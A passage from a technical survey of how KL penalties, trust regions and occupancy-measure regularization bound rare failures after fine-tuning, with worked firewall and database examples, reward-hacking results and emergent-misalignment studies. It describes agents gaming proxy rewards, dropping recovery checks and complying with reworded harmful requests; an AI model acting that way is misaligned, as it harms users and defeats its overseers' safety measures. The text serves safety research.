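where D′ is the fine-tuned chain's group inverse. This version averages the change over the reference policy's states but depends on how quickly the fine-tuned policy mixes. The two are easy to confuse, and taking the convenient half of each can give a completely wrong answer.

Suppose the reference policy in the slow-recovery example turns the firewall back on because it occasionally checks the settings. Fine-tuning teaches the agent that these checks earn no reward, so the recovery probability falls from 0.001 to one in a billion, while the entry probability stays at one in a million. In the long run, the share of time the firewall is off rises from 0.1% to 99.9%.

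A developer who measures the change on the reference policy's data will hardly notice it. The policies differ only when the firewall is off, which is rare under the reference, so the average total variation distance and the average KL (in nats) are both about one in a million per step. To bound the rise using an average over the reference's states, the developer must multiply the total variation distance by the fine-tuned chain's condition number, which is about 999,000. This gives 99.8 percentage points, exactly the true rise. Using the reference chain's condition number of 999 instead would wrongly limit the rise to 0.1 points.

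The developer therefore needs to know either the fine-tuned policy's mixing time or its distance from the reference policy on the states the fine-tuned policy visits, depending on the version. If a distance limit held in every state, including states nobody has seen, the developer could use the reference policy's mixing time alone.

A small enough limit in every state also prevents mixing from slowing much. Suppose the next-state distributions from any two states overlap by at least m under the reference policy. If each distribution changes by at most ε, they still overlap by at least m − 2ε. With quick recovery, where m is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the overlap is at least 0.498. With slow recovery, where m is only 0.001, the same ε makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. *Ergodicity Coefficient and Perturbation Bounds for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Mitrophanov, 2005) develops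 similar bounds for continuous time and gives a condition under which the altered chain still has a unique stationary distribution.

### Rare states and relative changes

A condition number can be small even when a rare failure becomes far more common. *Uniform Stability of Markov Chains* (Ipsen and Meyer, 1994) gives a three-state example in which changing the transition probabilities by about 0.0001 makes one state about 10,000 times as common, raising its long-run share from about one in 100 million to one in 10,000. Even if that state is a serious failure, the chain is stable by the usual definition, because no state's share changes by more than about 0.0001.

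They also prove a bound on the relative change in a single state's share:

relative change in the share ≤ longest mean time to reach the state × change in the transition matrix

The mean time is how long the reference chain takes on average to reach the state in question from the other state that takes longest. The change is the largest row sum of |E|, excluding that state's column. For the firewall, the mean time to reach the "off" state is a million steps and the change is 0.001, so the relative rise is at most 1,000. The true rises are 998 and 500 times the original share. A state's share can therefore be very sensitive in relative terms if the reference takes a very long time to reach that state, as it does for most failures that a developer would call rare.

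The long-run share of time spent in rare states changes little, even in relative terms, if fine-tuning alters behaviour only inside those states and the chain has a small condition number. For example, lowering the recovery probability from 0.5 to 0.499 raises the share of time in the bad state by only about 0.2% of its original value. When recovery is slow, the condition number is large, and the same 0.001 reduction makes the firewall stay off almost permanently.

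#### What entrywise bounds add

Another approach limits the relative change in each transition probability. *Sharp Entrywise Perturbation Bounds for Markov Chains* (Thiede, Van Koten and Weare, 2014) describes a theorem by O'Cinneide that needs no condition number. Suppose the chain has L states and the same transitions are possible under both policies. If every transition probability between different states changes by at most a factor of c, then each state's long-run share of time changes by at most a factor of c^L.

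For the firewall, L is 2. If fine-tuning doubles the entry probability and halves the recovery probability, the bad share rises at most fourfold. It goes from 0.0002% to 0.0008% with quick recovery and from 0.1% to 0.4% with slow recovery. The relative guarantee is the same in both cases and does not weaken as the failure becomes rarer.

This resembles the likelihood-ratio cap but limits decreases as well as increases. If the agent stops checking its firewall, the probability of leaving it off for another step rises only from 0.999 to almost 1, and nothing else becomes more probable. A per-step cap of 1.002 on increases would permit this, even though the change raises the bad share 1,000-fold. For a system that runs indefinitely, developers also need to prevent the policy from losing its recovery actions.

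The exponent L makes the theorem weak for larger systems. With 1,000 states and changes of at most 1% in each transition, it allows a state's share to grow about 21,000-fold. Thiede and colleagues replace it with a bound that treats each transition separately:

change in ln(share) ≤ sum over transitions from i to j of |change in probability| / Q(i, j)

Here Q(i, j) is a lower bound on the probability that the system, starting in state i, reaches state j before returning to i, where staying in i for a step counts as a return. The developer calculates Q from a matrix of minimum transition probabilities that must hold for both policies. Thiede and colleagues prove that the coefficients 1/Q are within a factor of two of the best possible for a bound of this form.

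Under the formula, making the direct route from i to j slightly more probable has little effect when Q is large, meaning the system often gets from i to j by other routes. With Q at 0.1, adding 0.001 to the direct route's probability changes every state's share by at most about 1%. The same addition can have an enormous effect when Q is tiny because the system almost never gets from i to j. For the firewall, Q from on to off is one in a million, and a sharper, logarithmic version of the bound allows the bad share to rise 1,001-fold, compared with true rises of 999-fold and 501-fold.

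Thiede and colleagues illustrate this with a particle that moves at random along a ring with two valleys separated by hills. The particle spends most of its time in the valleys and rarely crosses between them. As the number of positions on the ring grows, all eight condition numbers in Cho and Meyer's survey grow exponentially. Yet the long-run share of time spent at each position is insensitive to changes in many individual transitions, such as the step down from the top of a hill, though it is extremely sensitive to a new direct route between the valleys. By analogy, a developer should worry most about fine-tuning that creates a shortcut into a state the reference policy hardly ever reaches, or blocks the usual way out of it.

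### Trust regions for long-run averages

Most trust-region theory does not apply directly to long-run averages, because it discounts future rewards. With a discount factor γ, a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 the objective depends mainly on the next 100 steps or so. Letting γ approach 1 brings the discounted objective closer to the long-run average, but Zhang and Ross prove that the guarantee of Schulman and colleagues becomes uninformative in this limit.

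A tighter guarantee, which Achiam and colleagues proved in 2017, shows why. Under this guarantee, the surrogate objective's error in predicting the change per step is at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × A × average total variation distance

where the average is over the old policy's states, and A is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. Neither A nor the distance shrinks as γ approaches 1, but 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit. The proof behind such discounted bounds treats a disturbance as if it persisted until discounting made it negligible. It does not use the fact that the system may recover much sooner.

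Zhang and Ross first prove the long-run version of the performance difference lemma. The difference between two policies' average rewards is the average advantage of the new policy's actions over its own stationary distribution. They then bound the error from using the old policy's states instead, and obtain

2(κ − 1) × A × average total variation distance

The new factor κ is Kemeny's constant, the mean number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the stationary distribution. It does not depend on where the system starts. For two states it equals 1 + 1/(entry + recovery).

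The next table gives the permitted error for the firewall with quick recovery, counting each step with the firewall off as a loss of 1. The share of steps with the firewall off actually rises by 0.2 percentage points.

| Guarantee | Permitted error in the predicted rise |
|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.04 points |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 0.4 points |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9999 | 4 points |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999999 | 400 points |
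| Average reward, with Kemeny's constant | 0.0008 points |

When recovery is slow, the average-reward guarantee permits an error of almost 100 points. Zhang and Ross prove that the bound must be finite, but a bound this loose is useless.

The table uses Kemeny's constant for the fine-tuned policy. The published theorem uses the largest value over all policies, because an algorithm doesn't know the new policy in advance. The theorem also assumes that the system can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy, which rules out mistakes that cannot be undone. A second version allows states that the system leaves for good, but each policy must still have a single stationary distribution.

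Zhang and Ross built an algorithm on this theory and compared it with TRPO on simulated robots. On the hardest task, making a humanoid run without falling, their algorithm scored 50% higher than TRPO with its best discount factor in tests of up to 1,000 steps, and 913% higher in tests of up to 10,000. Robots trained with it completed all 10,000 steps in each of ten runs, whereas half of the TRPO robots fell within about 450 steps. Training for the long run clearly helped, but the experiment does not test the guarantee, because Zhang and Ross tuned the algorithm's KL limit by hand. As in TRPO, the limit is relative to the previous policy.

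### Estimating mixing for an agent with memory

A developer would struggle to calculate any of these bounds for a real agent. Zhang and Ross consider it impractical to compute their factor in large problems, and suggest using knowledge of the application to guess whether mixing is fast or slow. For a language-model agent, even defining the chain is difficult, because the state has to include the agent's memory and the condition of every system the agent can change. If the agent adds each step to a permanent log, the chain never returns to an earlier state and so has no stationary distribution.

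Limiting the memory makes the number of states finite but enormous. A window of 100,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible contents. Thiede and colleagues can calculate all their sensitivities with about as much computation as inverting one matrix, but that computation grows with the cube of the number of states. Kemeny's constant can also be large just because a system has many states, even if the system mixes quickly. If a system with a million states draws each new state independently from the stationary distribution, it mixes in one step, yet its Kemeny's constant is a million, while its geometric-mixing multiplier is 1.

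An alternative is to group all the states into "good" and "bad" and measure how often the agent crosses between them. The balance equation from the firewall example remains exact if "entry" and "recovery" are long-run frequencies, even though the grouped system is not a Markov chain. The grouped figures can therefore soundly describe a policy that has already run for long enough. But the reference policy's figures do not bound how a new policy will behave, because they hide differences between bad states.

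Even measuring how quickly the reference policy recovers from faults can be misleading. Suppose 99% of faults clear with probability 0.5 per step, but 1% corrupt the agent's notes and clear with probability 0.0001 per step. The average fault then lasts 102 steps. A developer who creates 50 faults at random from this mix and times the recoveries has a 60% chance of seeing none of the slow ones, and would then estimate an average of about two steps. The estimated share of time spent in a bad state would be about 50 times too low. Waiting for faults to occur naturally is slow, since a reference policy that makes one mistake in a million steps needs about 100 million steps to make 100 mistakes.

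The entrywise bounds also require reliable estimates of small transition probabilities. When a probability has a known margin of error, Thiede and colleagues use the lowest value within it. If that value is zero and no other route connects the two parts of the system, their method gives no bound. This is likely with rare failures, because the margin of error is often larger than the estimate.

Developers can instead force a system to mix quickly by restarting it. *Perturbed Markov Chains and Information Networks* (Abola, Biganda and colleagues, 2019) studies chains that restart from a fixed distribution with a small probability at each step, as in the PageRank method for ranking web pages. If the restart probability is 0.01, two copies of the system that restart together become identical at the first restart, which takes 100 steps on average. The distance between them after k steps is therefore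 at most 0.99^k, and the condition number is at most 100. If something outside the agent triggers the restarts, these bounds hold for every policy, including one that has lost its own means of recovery.

Suppose each restart in the slow-recovery example also turns the firewall on. Under the policy with the raised entry probability, the firewall is then off 8.3% of the time instead of 50%. Under the policy that stopped checking its settings, it is off 0.01% of the time instead of 99.9%.

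Abola and colleagues note that mixing stays slow if the restart probability is too small, but that a restart probability that is too large loses information about the original chain. For an agent, frequent restarts interrupt long tasks. Each restart also has to clear everything that could carry a fault forward, including the agent's notes and scheduled jobs. Restarts cannot recover deleted data or recall sent messages.

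## Closeness in actions against closeness in states reached

In the deleted-database example, the distance between the two policies' actions was the same with or without a backup, but the harm was very different. Some researchers therefore propose comparing the states the two policies reach.

### The occupancy measure

For a discount factor γ below 1, the occupancy measure of a policy is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over steps t of γ^t × [1 if the policy takes action a in state s at step t, otherwise 0]

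The factor 1 − γ makes the values of μ sum to one. If each run stops after any given step with probability 1 − γ, then μ(s, a) is the probability that the run ends with action a in state s. At γ = 0.999, such runs last 1,000 steps on average.

A policy's discounted average reward per step is the average of the reward over its occupancy measure μ. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the average rewards of two policies therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between their occupancy measures.

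In the database example at γ = 0.999, the total variation distance between the two policies' actions is about 0.001 in every state where the database exists. Without a backup, the database is missing for 0.1% of discounted time under the reference policy and 50% under the new one, so the occupancy measures are about 0.5 apart. If a backup restores the database before the next step, the occupancy measures are 0.001 apart.

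Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove a bound on the change in states from the change in actions:

distance between state occupancies ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × average distance between action probabilities

Both distances are total variation, and the average is over the states that the old policy visits. The proof resembles the one for stationary distributions. If d and d′ are the old and new state occupancies, P′ is the new transition matrix and E is the change in it, then

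d′ − d = γ × (dE + γdEP′ + γ²dEP′² + …)

The steps of the chain never enlarge the terms, but only the discount factor γ is guaranteed to shrink them, and its powers sum to 1/(1 − γ). In the database example, the bound allows a shift of almost 100 percentage points with or without a backup, but the actual shift is 50 points without a backup and zero with one.

### Small changes in action and large changes in state

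*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising the distance between the policies' occupancy measures instead of between their actions. Its example is a car on a coastal road beside a cliff. One sharp turn hardly changes the car's action probabilities but puts the car in states the reference policy never reaches.

They also prove that the average action KL per step can be arbitrarily small while the new policy loses almost all the true reward. In their example, an agent earns nothing until it takes a certain action, and then earns a reward at every step. Suppose the reference takes that action with 1% probability at each step and the new policy never does. At γ = 0.9999, the KL is only 0.01 nats per step, but the average reward falls from 0.99 to zero.

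The same example shows that a large change in actions can be harmless. Once the agent is earning, it can choose between two actions that lead to the same state, one very slightly better than the other. If the reference almost never picks the better action, the optimal policy is very far from the reference in action KL, even though the choice makes almost no difference.

The first half of this argument depends on averaging the KL per step. The discounted total in the example is about 100 nats, a distance at which the event bound gives no protection either. In fact, the total always covers the occupancy measure:

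KL between occupancy measures ≤ expected sum over steps t of γ^t × KL at step t

A limit on the discounted total KL is at least as strict as the same limit on occupancy KL. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because recording only the last state and action of a run discards the rest of the run. The advantage of limiting occupancy KL instead is that the policy can still change in ways that don't affect which states it ends up in.

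### The theorem on correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, a revised version of the paper, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan consider a flawed training reward good enough to optimise if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They call such a reward an r-correlated proxy. The two rewards may differ without limit elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

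Their theorem measures each reward in standard deviations under the reference policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's. The proof standardises both rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can change this mean by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

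Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25. Then the true reward must rise if the proxy rises by more than 0.3 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by 0.45, the true reward rises by at least 0.19. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calculates the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation, here a rise of 0.23. Both formulas give a positive result once the proxy gain exceeds 0.3, but the exact one leads to a different penalty. In five environments, policies trained with that penalty had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the original method.

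Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on the average action divergence per step can give such a guarantee in every environment. In their counterexample, the reference policy moves from a good state to a bad one with a tiny probability per step, and the new policy doubles that probability. The penalty can be negligible, but the bad state's share of the time spent in these two states rises from a half to about two thirds.

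Like other limits on chi-squared divergence, the theorem's limit allows a rare failure to become much more common. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward, with a standard deviation of 1, except in a failure state where the true reward is −100 and the proxy takes its average value. If the reference policy spends a millionth of its time in that state, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.995. At a chi-squared divergence of about 2, a new policy can gain 1 in ordinary reward while spending 0.1% of its time in the failure state, a thousand times as much as the reference. Its true reward still rises by about 0.9, as the theorem guarantees.

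The theorem also requires that the new policy visit only state-action pairs that the reference visits. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation does not cover other pairs, so the true reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

### Estimating occupancy

Nobody can list every state of a realistic environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs

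score(s, a) = ln( new occupancy / reference occupancy )

The discriminator's average score over the new policy's data is the occupancy KL. Averaging the exponential of the score and then subtracting one gives the chi-squared divergence. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) subtracts a penalty based on the score from the proxy reward at each step. It then updates the policy, collects new data and retrains the discriminator. The penalty can use states and actions together or states alone.

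### Results in four simulated environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on four control tasks.

- **Traffic:** the agent controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commuting time. Without a penalty, a controlled car stops on the ramp forever so that highway traffic can flow.
- **Glucose:** the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The proxy counts the cost of insulin and the true reward measures the patient's health risk.
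- **Pandemic:** the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants on a small grid. Standing at a sprinkler makes all the plants look watered.

The reference policies for the first three tasks imitated a standard driver model, an insulin controller, and a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, respectively. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight tried (higher is better). For each task, the occupancy rows use the better of two versions, one based on states alone and the other on states and actions.

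| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −599 | −29.6 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −48.9 | −10.24 | 7.62 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −47.5 | −10.68 | 9.17 |
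| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty's advantage is clearest for glucose, where it achieved most of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, while action penalties gave no improvement over the reference. In traffic, the two kinds of penalty differ by little more than the variation between runs. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty beat the reference, but stopping unpenalised training when the true reward peaked did better still, at −9.18. A developer could not do that in practice, because the true reward is unknown.

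The same problem affects the choice of penalty weight. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest picking the weight at which the divergence drops most sharply from its value at a slightly smaller weight. With KL penalties, this rule worked for occupancy in three of the four tasks. In the glucose task, it gave a true reward of −159 thousand with states alone and −182 thousand with states and actions, both much worse than the reference. Action penalties chosen this way did worse than the reference in all four tasks. An occupancy penalty that is slightly too weak can also do much worse than no penalty. In the pandemic task, this happened when the weight on state-only KL was halved from 0.012 to 0.006, which lowered the median true reward from −10.6 to −58.

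Occupancy KL was also a better warning sign of reward hacking than action KL. Depending on the task, a stretch of training with reward hacking had a larger occupancy KL than a stretch without it 94% to 100% of the time, and a larger action KL 79% to 98% of the time.

A fifth experiment used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A small reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, and the best KL penalty gave 16.81. GPT-4o mini preferred the chi-squared models to the reference in 52% to 54% of comparisons. The median for the KL models was 51.5%, but one of the five runs hacked the reward and won only 12%. These results support the choice of chi-squared over KL, but they do not compare occupancy with actions, because the two coincide when a model writes a single reply.

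### Rare states and brief failures

A discriminator can learn only from states in its data. In these experiments, each round of training used between 3,000 and 100,000 steps. If fine-tuning raises the rate of a failure from one in a million steps to one in 100,000, a batch of 3,000 steps has only a 3% chance of containing an example. A failure that becomes common is much easier to detect, because the new policy's data then contains many examples and the reference data almost none.

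Laidlaw and colleagues also had to limit the penalty at each step, to 0.1 in the pandemic task, because training broke down numerically without a limit. An exploit that adds more than this to the proxy reward at a step therefore still increases the reward after the penalty, however rarely the reference policy visited that state. Results changed little when the limits were ten times larger or smaller, but those results were average rewards, which are a poor measure of rare failures.

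An occupancy penalty can also be small for a serious but brief failure. Suppose an agent leaks a password once in every 1,000-step episode, while the reference does so in one episode in a million. With all steps weighted equally, the occupancy KL is only 0.013 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for the whole episode. The penalty works properly only if the state records the leak, so that every later step also counts as different.

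Some improvements require visiting new states, and an occupancy penalty discourages those improvements too. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that uses no reference policy. The agent predicts the results of training with and without each surprising new experience, scores both results with its current estimate of reward, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the score. In four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The method needs initial data free of reward hacking, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates.

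### Language-model agents

When a language model writes one reply, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy KL then equals the discounted sum of the KL at each token. The usual KL penalty is therefore already an occupancy penalty in this setting, and they give this as the reason it has worked well for language models.

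An agent that runs commands can reach the same result in many ways, so its distance from the base policy in actions can differ from its distance in states reached, depending on how the developer defines the state. If the state is the full transcript, including every response from the environment, each state has only one possible history. The environment's probabilities cancel, and the KL divergence over states equals the KL divergence over actions. Measuring states therefore helps only if the developer compares states of the outside world, such as which files exist and which messages the agent has sent. Two agents that word their commands differently but leave the same files behind would then count as close.

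Work on language-model agents has used occupancy mainly to improve performance. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) replaces the usual limit on actions with one on state-action occupancy, so that an agent learns to return to an expert's path after straying from it. *TeamTR* (2026), a method for training teams of agents, still limits the average KL per token and uses occupancy only in its proof, to bound how far the team's states can shift. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly bounds the shift in the partial texts an agent produces within one turn. Neither bound separates harmless shifts, such as a change of wording, from harmful ones, such as a command that deletes a database.

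*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) comes closer to comparing outcomes. Its method, PARED, compares selected features of whole replies, though the paper also describes how a discriminator could match a model's text to human text token by token. For an agent, the selected features could include the state of its files and accounts. The developer would have to choose them in advance, and a failure that changes none of them would not increase the measured distance.

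## Whether closeness on the training prompts carries over to other prompts

The distance between two language models depends on which prompts the developer averages over. A KL penalty averages over the training prompts, which may all be mathematics problems, but users will also ask about medicine, law and weapons. The event bound limits the failure rate only for the mix of prompts on which the developer knows the KL.

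As the earlier example of a rare phrase showed, the average KL can be low even when the policy has changed a lot on prompts that are rare in training. If the training set contains no harmful requests, the average doesn't limit how much the policy can change on them, and any protection has to come from how the network generalises.

### Directions that the training prompts hardly touch

A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so we can ask what a low KL on the training prompts implies about the weights. For a small change u in the weights, the approximation that Schulman and colleagues use is

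KL on the training prompts ≈ ½ × uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute F, we draw prompts from the training set and replies from the reference policy, take the gradient g of each reply's log-probability with respect to the weights, and average the products ggᵀ. The formula has no linear term because the KL is zero at u = 0 and cannot go below zero, so its slope there is zero. F is the matrix of second derivatives at that point.

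The quantity uᵀFu is the average of (g·u)², and g·u is roughly the change in a reply's log-probability. The KL is therefore about half the mean squared change in the log-probabilities of replies to the training prompts. Latif and colleagues point out that the weights can move a long way in any direction where F is small while barely increasing the KL.

Suppose a model has two adjustable weights, A and B. Raising A by 1 raises the log-odds of a correct answer to a mathematics problem by 1 and has no other effect. Raising B by 1 raises the log-odds of complying with a harmful request by 1 and the log-odds of a correct mathematics answer by 0.01. The reference policy solves half of the problems and complies with 0.1% of harmful requests. If B rises by 7, the KL on mathematics problems is 0.0006 nats, but the model complies with 52% of harmful requests.

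The reward on mathematics hardly depends on B either, so plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the reward, moves B only a hundredth as far as A. When accuracy has risen from 50% to 95%, compliance with harmful requests has risen only from 0.1% to 0.103%. But the widely used optimiser Adam rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so A and B move about equally far. When accuracy reaches 95% with Adam, compliance has risen to 1.8%. The KL on mathematics problems is 0.49 nats in both cases, so penalising it gives the safer result no advantage.

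### A penalty computed under a safety instruction

This gap can appear even when the training prompts include harmful requests. In another attempt to make VibeThinker-3B safer, Latif and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests, with a KL penalty of β = 0.04. Each training request came with a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests. They left this system prompt out of the final test because people who download an open model may not include it.

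The penalty therefore compared the two policies only in chats with the instruction, and F describes only those chats. The logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but over a reply of 790 tokens it could total 1.5 nats, enough for the event bound to allow a failure rate of 1% to rise to about 47%. Even that limit would apply only in chats with the instruction. As Latif and colleagues conclude, the small logged values do not bound the change in the unsafe rate in plain chat.

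The unsafe rate in plain chat was 15.4% before this training and 15.2% after it, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −1.9 to +1.6 points. Qwen2.5-3B, the model VibeThinker-3B's developers started from, had a rate of 10.5%. So the training did not measurably change safety in plain chat, where the guarantee did not apply, although the average reward on validation prompts that included the instruction rose from 0.85 to 0.91. The missing instruction may not fully explain this difference, because the validation and test runs also used different prompts and sampling settings.

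Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%. Chance could explain this drop, but only barely, and much of it came from replies that never reached a final answer. If the drop is real, low KL on the training prompts did not prevent the policy from losing ability on other prompts.

Context can change how safe a model is even when its weights stay fixed. When Latif and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, though chance could explain the second rise. Rewording had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests in SORRY-Bench, and with 91.5% when they were reworded in the most effective of 20 styles. A fine-tuned policy that exactly matched this model would be just as vulnerable,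 so the developer also has to measure p on the prompts and in the mode that users will choose.

The anchor that made VibeThinker-3B safer, described earlier, does not depend on the training prompts because it pulls all the weights back equally. This amounts to replacing F with the identity matrix. To turn this into a limit on the unsafe rate, a developer would need to know how much the rate can change per unit of movement in the weights, which Latif and colleagues did not estimate.

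### Forgetting and KL on the new task

In practice, closeness on one task often carries over to others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

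Among models equally skilled at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less. The KL on the new task's prompts predicted how much a model forgot, regardless of the training method. For the language models, a quadratic curve in the KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested many possible predictors of forgetting on a small network that first learned to classify both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only on digits, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The next table gives the share of variation in forgetting that each predictor explained.

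| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(ref ‖ new) on the new task | 96% |
| KL(new ‖ ref) on the new task | 93% |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 80% |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information on the old task | 58% |
| Change in internal activity (squared distance) | 55% |
| Change in weights, unweighted | 34% |

The low figure for the Fisher-weighted change is surprising, since for tiny changes this measure should track the KL on the old task. Training may have moved the network too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

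Many ways of labelling the digits count as correct, so Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which correct labelling was closest to the original network's answers. Supervised training on that labelling caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. This suggests that forgetting depends on the policy that training produces, and that the algorithm matters because it affects which policy that is.

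Reinforcement learning tends to reach a nearby policy because it learns from the model's own replies. If we sample from the reference and discard the wrong replies, the remaining distribution has the smallest KL(new ‖ ref) of any policy that is always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such policy. One condition, which neural networks do not generally satisfy, is that any mixture of two available policies is also available. Supervised training copies answers from outside the model, which may be very far from what the model would have written.

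Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Lai and colleagues, in 2025, attributed this to its use of wrong answers, which it makes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the chemistry task. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO, a method that learns from fixed examples of right and wrong answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results support the explanation that training on the model's own samples reduces forgetting, though they come from only one task.

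In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) give evidence that KL is not the whole explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B to translate between more than 100 languages and compared methods that produced about the same drift, which they define as KL(ref ‖ new) averaged over general prompts. The next table groups the methods by drift and gives the change in average score on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning.

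| Training method | KL (nats) | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training with a weak KL penalty | 0.23 | −23.6 |
| Bottom 4 layers, then top 16 | 0.22 | −3.4 |
| Bottom 4 layers, then top 8 | 0.12 | +0.1 |
| LoRA (compact updates to the weights) | 0.11 | −7.7 |
| Bottom 16 layers only | 0.10 | −3.1 |
| Supervised training with a medium KL penalty | 0.09 | −11.0 |

At a KL of about 0.1 nats, the change in general ability ranges from almost nothing to a loss of 11 points, depending on which weights the method changes and how. The bottom-4-and-top-8 version also improved translation, while both versions with a KL penalty made it slightly worse. A smaller KL still usually goes with less forgetting, but two policies at the same KL can differ greatly in what they have lost.

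Neither study measured whether models still refuse harmful requests. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and 14 other aspects of behaviour, such as truthfulness, bias and power-seeking. They used supervised fine-tuning with a penalty on KL(new ‖ ref) to train two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics and programming.

| β | Average change per measure (points) | Measures that clearly shifted (of 112) |
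|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

A strong penalty on mathematics and programming halved the average change in unrelated behaviour, while a weak one made little difference. Elcock and colleagues note that the penalty pulls behaviour back towards the reference whether the change was good or bad, so it also undid some improvements. In their main comparison, supervised training without a penalty produced about as many improvements as declines.

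### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. This is the most severe test because the danger is the spread from training prompts to other prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had trained to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to everyday questions.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in one of four fields and computed the penalty only on that training data. GPT-4o mini judged the model's answers to general questions and to new questions from the training field. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the answers to general questions were misaligned. The table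 gives the rates after fine-tuning.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed over 90% of the misaligned answers to general questions, even though it never compared the two models on such questions. This was partly because the model learned less of everything, since harmful answers in the training field also fell, though by less. The difference was clearer with a weaker penalty on the code data, which cut misaligned general answers from 4.0% to 0.5% while the rate in the training field fell only from 51.6% to 50.2%. On the legal data, the same weaker penalty left the general rate at 18.4%.

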